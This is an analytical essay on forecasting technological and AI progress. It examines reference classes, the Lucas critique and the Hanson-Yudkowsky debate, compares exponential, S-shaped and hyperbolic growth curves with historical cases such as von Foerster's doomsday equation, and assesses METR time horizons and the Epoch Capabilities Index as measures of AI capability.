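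All three took what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the **outside view**, which means estimating from similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. This works well in experiments on everyday plans. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping are usually too optimistic, and imagining the details makes them more so. They would do better to recall when they finished last year.

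Yudkowsky accepts these results, but he points out that this year's Christmas shopping is very similar to last year's, while self-improving AI may differ more from farming and Moore's law than they differ from each other. When everyone finds a different comparison obvious, he takes it as a sign that they are extrapolating too far. He also thinks Hanson is too precise in predicting that the economy's doubling time will be between a month and a year in its next phase of growth. He admits that this objection is suspect, because it amounts to "I don't know, so you can't know either".

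Disagreement about the right comparison is a good reason to give a wide range, but not to ignore past cases. A forecaster can give some weight to several reference classes. A forecast based only on a detailed story about how AI will develop is the kind that did badly in the experiments.

### Many curves fit the same data

Even after choosing the data, a forecaster has to decide what pattern they show. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in 1955 with an invented word, **grue**. In one version, an object is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, one first dug up in 2031 will be blue.

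Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition contains a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words someone starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions that came true.

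The same problem arises with numbers. Suppose a metric has yearly values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. If it keeps doubling, the next value will be 16, and ten years after the first measurement it will be 1,024. But a cubic curve also passes through all four points, and it gives 15 and 176 for the same two years. The data alone don't favor either curve, though forecasters usually prefer simple formulas, and the cost hindcasts support this preference.

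A forecaster also can't settle the matter by looking for a usual shape of progress, because the growth records Yudkowsky lists differ widely. For example, exponentially more computing power gave chess programs only linear gains in their ratings, but human ancestors didn't need ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He warns against choosing whichever case resembles what one already believes about AI. All these records can be accurate, because they describe different kinds of investment in intelligence.

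Moore's law raises a version of the grue problem without any invented words. We can describe the record as computing power doubling every 18 months, or as computing power doubling every 18 months while humans do the research. Both descriptions fit the period when humans did all of the research, but they lead to different forecasts for a time when machines do it.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Past data had shown that inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was lower, a pattern called the Phillips curve. This suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When it stopped, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted.

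In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas drew a general lesson from this, now known as the **Lucas critique**. A pattern in past data may fail when the process behind it changes, so economists predicting the effect of a new policy should model the people whose decisions produced the pattern. Forecasters should therefore expect a trend to break when someone changes the conditions that produced it.

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AI. He describes asking Kurzweil about a chart in which computing power followed the same trend until a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. He asked why a trend produced by human engineers should continue unchanged once such powerful minds existed. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky notes that the reply was impromptu and that Kurzweil may have changed his position since.

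Yudkowsky thinks Moore's law depended on how hard chips are to improve and how quickly engineers could solve the problems, so faster engineers should make faster progress. As an extreme case, he imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people and get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed 18 months to double the power of their computers, since that would feel like 1.5 million years to them.

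Yudkowsky also describes an equally simple extrapolation in the other direction. If researchers run on the computers they are improving, each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, so computer speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe this as a numerical forecast, but he thought it was a useful hint that progress would speed up.

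The most important objection is that factories and experiments don't speed up just because researchers think faster. Kurzweil suggested another possibility, that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if difficulty rose by just the right amount when AI began doing the research.

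This is a good reason not to assume that the old trend will continue exactly, but it isn't enough to predict the new rate. A trend can also slow when the conditions it depends on end. Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into successive generations of chips. If an industry can no longer increase its spending like this, its progress may slow even if its researchers become more productive.

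### Hanson's demand for familiar tests

Hanson objected to how Yudkowsky reasoned. "Difficulty" and "optimisation power" are much harder to measure than transistors per chip. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson argued that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent. He called the distant future "just the wrong place to try new things" and said people should first show that an abstraction is useful in cases they know well.

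*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints posts in which Hanson explores the idea of self-improvement by imagining a company called UberTool. The company uses its tools to make better tools, then uses those to make still better ones, until it can take over most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

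The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Their tools didn't seem to have made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

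If Hanson is right, technological progress should be easier to forecast in aggregate, because it doesn't depend on a few breakthroughs. A sudden takeover by one small team would also be less likely. But Engelbart is only one case, and his team lost its funding, which would have stopped many projects whether or not their tools were improving themselves.

Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it, and how much early gains help produce later ones. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. In his later paper, he adds that essentially unchanged human brains have carried out all technological progress so far. Better tools helped engineers, but engineers couldn't use them to redesign their own brains.

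If Yudkowsky is right that redesigning minds makes a large difference, neither side can fully test his theory against past technology, because nobody has been able to redesign a mind. That also leaves him with less evidence for the theory. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

They also disagreed about what a model may leave out. Hanson had modelled an economy of emulations (software copies of human brains). His model included the effect of adding workers, but not of making minds larger or better designed. Hanson said he didn't think these effects were negligible, but that nearly every model has to leave out something important. Yudkowsky answered that the omitted improvements would all speed up growth, so Hanson's forecasts would be too low. This is convincing only if Hanson hadn't also left out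 large obstacles, such as slow experiments.

Yudkowsky suggests modelling how chess programs improve with computing power and total programming time. This part of his proposal would meet Hanson's demand. Researchers could test such a model against past records, which include both inputs. They could then apply it to AI research with some evidence that it works, but they would still be guessing about any effect that appears only when the programmers are machines.

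### What forecasters can still predict

MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out the forecast that by 2028 an AI will be able to replace a software company's entire coding staff, because people already know what the work is. Popper's argument doesn't rule it out either, provided that the forecaster gives a probability and says what has to stay the same. But the forecaster could not describe a radically new method that would make such an AI possible, or justify being certain about the date.

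A forecaster can give a narrower range of dates for the AI if many small improvements to present methods are enough, because the past rate of progress is then useful evidence. If the AI needs a single new idea, the forecaster would have to allow for anything from a year to several decades, even knowing how long such ideas take on average.

The Lucas critique limits how far ahead forecasters can safely extend a trend. A rate of progress measured when people did nearly all AI research is better evidence about the next year than about a time when AI does most of it. To forecast that later period, forecasters need a model of how research effort, computing power and experiments combine to produce progress. Such a model can still support a forecast, but the forecast should have a wider range because nobody has yet been able to test the model under those conditions.

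## Exponential, S-shaped and hyperbolic curves

A forecaster has to choose a curve before extending a trend to a date. Most long-range forecasts use one of three shapes, which differ in what happens to the growth rate, the percentage a quantity gains each year, as the quantity gets larger.

In **exponential growth**, the rate stays the same:

dx/dt = a·x

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is how fast it is increasing, and a is the growth rate. Every doubling takes the same amount of time.

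In **S-shaped growth**, the rate falls as the quantity approaches a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve:

dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/C)

C is the ceiling. While x is a tiny fraction of C, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. When x reaches half of C, the growth rate has halved, and from then on each year's gain in x is smaller than the last.

In **hyperbolic growth**, the rate rises with size:

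dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

The growth rate is now a·x^b, where b is positive. If b is 1, the percentage growth rate doubles when the quantity doubles.

These curves can look alike for a long time. In the table, all three start at 100 and initially grow by 2% a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbolic curve has b = 1.

| Year | Exponential | S-shaped | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
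| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 25 | 165 | 162 | 200 |
| 45 | 246 | 232 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 739 | 506 | infinite since year 50 |
| 200 | 5,460 | 904 | |

After ten years, a measurement error of 3% would completely hide the differences between the curves. The exponential and the S-curve are still within 6% of each other after 45 years, even though only the S-curve has a ceiling.

### Why the ceiling is hard to find

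On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in a straight line as x increases and reaches zero at the ceiling. Before the bend, a forecaster has data from only one end of that line and has to extend it a long way to find the ceiling.

Suppose a metric stands at 1 and would grow by 40% a year if it had no ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 it grows by 39.6%, and with a ceiling of 1,000 by 39.96%. To tell the two ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to detect a difference of about a third of a percentage point, and real technologies fluctuate far more than that. Solar prices, for example, typically departed from their average yearly change by about 15%.

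When growth is fast, a large error in the estimated ceiling causes only a small error in the predicted date of the bend. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the bend by less than six years if growth is 40% a year, but by nearly 58 years if it is 4%.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that very fast growth usually runs into limits and levels off, forming an S-curve. They say nobody knows at what point growth would start to slow if AI took over AI research.

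### Stacked S-curves

A series of S-curves can add up to one long exponential. Computing hardware is the usual example. Engineers built computers from vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits, moving on as each approach ran into limits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which compounds to roughly 37 billion-fold. When single-processor speed stalled in 2004, chipmakers continued this growth by putting more processors on each chip.

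Successive S-shaped curves can combine into exponential growth. If each way of building computers levels off at ten times the computing power per dollar of the one before, and a new one takes over every 5.7 years, computing power per dollar rises by an average of 1.5-fold a year, even though each technology stalls. If successors began to arrive half as often, growth would fall to about 1.22-fold a year.

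An engineer who predicted in 2000 that single processors would stop getting much faster would have been right, but computing kept getting cheaper. Someone who extends the long exponential assumes that successor technologies will keep arriving at about the same pace. They don't have to describe those technologies, but they do need some reason to think more will keep coming.

The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* treats long records such as Moore's law as a reason to expect technology in general to grow at least exponentially. The economist Thomas Philippon disagrees about whole economies. He found that the efficiency with which countries turn labour and capital into output rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. Its percentage growth rate therefore drifts towards zero, even though living standards keep improving.

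### How a hyperbola produces a date

An exponential gets as large as anyone likes if they wait long enough. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a particular date, which we can work out from the growth equation:

1. The growth rate is g = a·x^b.
2. When x grows by 1%, x^b grows by about b%. The growth rate therefore grows at a rate of b·g, which means dg/dt = b·g².
3. The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, changes by −(dg/dt)/g² per year, which equals −b.
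4. So 1/g counts down by b every year. When it reaches zero, g and x are both infinite.

The time left until that date is therefore:

T = 1/(b·g)

where g is today's growth rate. If g is 2%, then 1/g is 50. With b = 1, the countdown takes 50 years, and with b = 0.5 it takes 100. A forecaster who started in 2026 would give a date of 2076 in one case and 2126 in the other.

Real data do not determine b much more precisely than this. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports fits to world output equivalent to a b of between 0.5 and 0.75, which at 2% growth implies that output becomes infinite in 67 to 100 years. The date also depends on the period chosen. Growth between 500 and 1000 CE implies an infinite economy around 2100, while growth between 1300 and 1950 implies one in the late twentieth century.

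If b is exactly zero, the equation gives exponential growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls this a knife-edge condition in economic models, since growth fades if the exponent is slightly too low and runs to infinity if it is slightly too high. Measurements cannot establish that b is exactly zero, but a very small b hardly matters in practice. With b = 0.01 and growth of 2%, the curve would take 5,000 years to reach infinity.

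### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast appears in *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*. Biologists often used the logistic curve for populations, and it had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for limited food. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans might be different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at supporting itself and grow faster.

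They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was only about 7%, over a period in which population grew more than tenfold. The fit corresponds to a b of about 1.01 in the growth equation. With b this close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the infinity. In 1960, 67 years before the infinity, population should have been doubling about every 33 years, and it was doubling about every 30. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the formula's later doubling times as five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

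The paper's title named Friday, 13 November 2026, though the calculated date had a margin of five and a half years either way. The day was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the choice a joke in an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and wanted to show that society would have to regulate its population. Von Foerster's paper supports this reading. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and estimates that holding the population steady would require cutting the birth rate by about half.

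Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These hindcasts give each ruler an equation that the researchers chose after seeing the data up to 1958, so they are less impressive than they sound. When the researchers ran the curve backwards, it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

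The forecast failed first on the growth rate and later on population size. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and has since fallen by half. But population stayed close to the formula's prediction for another quarter of a century. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that it was still slightly ahead of the prediction in 1994.

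Anyone who compared only total population with the curve would have noticed the break about 25 years late, because a change in the growth rate takes time to show in the total. In 1968 the formula implied growth of only about 1.7% a year. The real population was growing faster than that, and it stayed above the curve until the 1990s. By 1994 the formula implied growth of 3% a year, about twice the actual rate. In November 2022, when the world reached 8 billion people, the formula gave 45 billion.

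The formula failed because people began to have fewer children. For most of history, a better way of growing food eventually led to more people, and more people had more ideas. Once richer families chose to have fewer children, extra output no longer led to extra people. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut the paper had called for. Nobody could have predicted this fall from the population record alone, because nothing similar had happened in any earlier century.

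### Hanson's growth modes

World output might be a better measure of humanity's capacity to innovate than population, because it kept growing quickly after birth rates fell. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. A single hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, while a series of successively faster exponentials had an average error of less than 2%.

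In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The switch to farming was sharp, but the switch to industry was so gradual that industry would not become the larger part of output until 2020. Hanson treated the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as a possible mode before hunting. Counting that mode, each mode was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If a new mode brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double about every two weeks.

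Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would begin by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as some earlier mode had. His preferred model gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode he used, and two of those dates had already passed. A simpler model, which added exponentials together, gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Each of these dates is based on a single past transition.

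Hanson also ran a hindcast from 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the switch to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that these models estimate growth rates more reliably than timing. The simpler model's accurate prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hanson chose the number of exponentials after seeing the twentieth-century data.

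Growth since 2000 provides another check on Hanson's preferred equation. The equation implies growth of about 5.5% a year at the point where industry overtakes farming, but world output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

Hanson's estimates of the next mode's doubling time also changed a good deal. His *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list post, gave a range of one month to four years, and by 2000 his estimate was about two weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the evidence only weakly suggested a new mode within a century.

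### Roodman's model of world output

Hanson's jumps between modes could instead be fluctuations in one long acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tested this by adding a random shock to the hyperbolic equation, so that the growth rate at every moment depends on the size of the economy, a constant, and the shock. As in a random walk, shocks have lasting effects. A plague can delay later inventions by centuries, and a lucky early invention can bring all the others forward.

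Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. In a set of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE, and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of another set of 10,000 simulations.

With 2019 output as the starting point, the model's median date for output to reach infinity was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability of avoiding an explosion in the model was about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that including chance would make one possible but not inevitable.

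The range of 16 years covers only the error in estimating that median. It doesn't include the uncertainty that random shocks add to the actual date, and it assumes that the equation is right and that Roodman chose the right data. Other defensible choices moved the median to 2041 or 2060. When he fitted the same model to population instead of output, the median was 2175.

The model also fits the last two centuries less well than its fit to the whole record suggests. Roodman refitted it using only the data before each date and compared each forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near or above the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output since 1990 has been unusually low relative to them. The blow-up formula implies that a curve with b = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth was about 3.7%, and starting from that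 rate moves the date to around 2069.

Economists usually expect steady growth instead, and output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman replies that standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume technology improves at a fixed rate. If a richer economy can invest more in technology, as seems realistic, the same models tend to predict explosive growth or collapse. His criticism of the theory is fair, but two centuries of fairly steady growth in a leading economy are evidence against an explosion as early as 2047.

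Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model is being applied outside the conditions it describes, because new ideas take time to spread, natural resources are limited, and people change their behaviour. When he added resources that economic activity uses up to the model, the simulated economy took off and then crashed. He concludes that the long-run path is less stable than recent growth suggests, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

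### How often technologies jump

The curves so far are smooth, apart from random shocks. A forecaster also needs to know how often a technology leaps far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such leaps in 38 historical trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention now raises it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

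Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
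- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missiles
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

Nuclear weapons brought the most extreme jump in technology that most people would recognise. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

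AI Impacts chose trends that it thought were likely to contain jumps, so the share that did (12 of 38, or 32%) is a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. It estimates that about four of the 50 (8%) would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump, and suggests that even this may be too high.

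Several jumps came from gradual progress that the metric did not capture. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace, an AI Impacts researcher, explains the transatlantic flight this way. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber in 1919, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. Someone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes, instead of the Atlantic record, could have anticipated the jump.

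The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researchers compare it with. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of British warships had been following a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following the curve, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

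Large, robust jumps occurred in a given trend about once every thousand years on average, though most happened after 1800 and the average includes long early periods with poor data. On average, they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. A smooth curve is therefore a sensible starting point for forecasting the next few years of a technology, with some allowance for a jump. Jumps were more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress, but the record for image recognition covered only a few years.

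After a jump, a forecaster should be slower to assume that the old growth rate will return. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at some point changed speed sharply, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that someone should check. If it is correct, a jump often starts a faster trend, and a forecaster who adds the jump but keeps the old slope will still predict too little progress.

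## Whether measured AI capability follows a trend

AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and each covers a single skill. Forecasts of very capable AI need a metric that covers more kinds of work and stays usable as AI goes from failing almost every task to completing almost every one. Ordinary test scores do not stay usable over that range.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the best AIs have all scored between 88% and 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Someone extending the flat part of that curve would wrongly conclude that AI had stopped improving, when the test could just no longer measure the improvement.

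Two metrics are designed to last longer: METR's time horizon and the **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score automatically. Its January 2026 suite had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours.
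2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. When it can't get a usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. An AI attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
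5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers that METR adjusts to fit the AI's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

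METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An AI with that β and a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

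To get a trend, METR plots the time horizons of successive AIs against their release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR doesn't use the release dates to compute the horizons. The method therefore doesn't build in the exponential growth that METR found.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AIs are usually several times faster at the tasks they can do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

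### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI doesn't use human times. Epoch AI starts with the scores of many AIs on many published benchmarks. It gives each AI one number for ability, C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

It then finds the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. An AI whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

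AIs that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose one AI scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard test, and a newer AI takes only the hard test and scores 60%. The fit gives the newer AI a higher ability and implies that it would do very well on the easy test. When AIs start to get full marks on one benchmark, harder benchmarks can replace it on the same scale.

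Exam boards use the same kind of statistics, called item-response theory, to compare pupils who took different exams. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time horizon is another application of it, with difficulty measured by how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI doesn't use human times, which lets it combine far more benchmarks but makes its scores harder to interpret. A ten-point gain anywhere on the scale raises the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but it doesn't correspond to any amount of work.

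### The trend and its revisions

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the task suite used to estimate the original seven-month doubling time. The update dropped 15 tasks, added 73, and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates and the yearly growth each implies.

| Suite | AIs released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
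|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, with no change in the AIs. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two estimates of the doubling time since 2023 have overlapping 95% intervals, of 107 to 161 days and 129 to 211 days, so the difference between them is not large relative to their uncertainty.

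The choice of period matters more. With the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was just over half that for 2019 to 2025.

METR extended the suite again on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This doubling time is close to the January figures for AIs released since 2024 and about half the original seven months.

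The best ECI score has also been rising quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, a five-point rise takes about four months.

### Did progress speed up after 2024?

Time horizons suggest that progress sped up, though the change was hard to see at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a jump to eight-hour horizons by then, but the jump didn't happen, and progress was only about 50% faster than before.

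Epoch AI has found a similar change in the ECI, which began to rise nearly twice as fast in early 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own rate of progress on the index has roughly doubled again since October 2025.

The agreement between two metrics with different methods is reassuring, but they are not independent, because they measure the same AIs, often on the same kinds of work. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Both metrics rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so both could rise faster because companies found a better way to train for such tasks, even if other abilities were improving at the old rate.

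If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the speed-up could also be temporary. A company can quickly multiply the computing power it uses for a method while that method takes up only a small share of its total. Once the share is large, the computing power used for the method can grow only about as fast as the total. METR's November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

The data also don't show which curve to extend. METR found that an exponential fit the results for AIs released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable models fit the January 2026 data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR doesn't try to fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling.

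### Errors that shift every horizon

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or from a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

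The slope is steadier than the level because the trend depends only on the ratios between AIs' horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every AI's horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper.

An error that affects only the long tasks would distort the measured rate of improvement, because it would change the results of recent AIs but not older ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows.

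There is also reason to suspect that the measured horizons are too high. METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. In an analysis for METR (March 2026), Alexander Barry found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Barry's rough correction would cut the horizons of the best AIs by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

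Over several years, even a fairly large error of this kind has little effect on the slope. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours, an increase of 7.5 doublings. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 24 hours, the increase would be 8.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be 12% shorter.

Over a few months, the same error can greatly change the estimated doubling time. Lee gives GPT-5 a horizon of three hours in August 2025. Opus 4.6 came six months later with a horizon of 12 hours, which is two doublings, or one every three months. If the true horizon for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours, the doubling time would be six months, and if it were 24 hours, the doubling time would be two months. All three horizons for Opus 4.6 are within METR's error bars, so a single impressive new AI is very weak evidence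 that the trend has changed.

### Where human time says little about difficulty

The method also depends on a steady relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's results for 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time tasks take humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch, their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did. The estimates changed most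 for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4.

The trend may still hold, even though AI had to pass through the flat stretch to reach today's horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' underlying abilities, which don't depend on human times in the same way. After rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. They think METR's straight-line fit may be measuring general ability on the suite by accident. If so, that ability is what has grown steadily, and its conversion into minutes and hours is less reliable.

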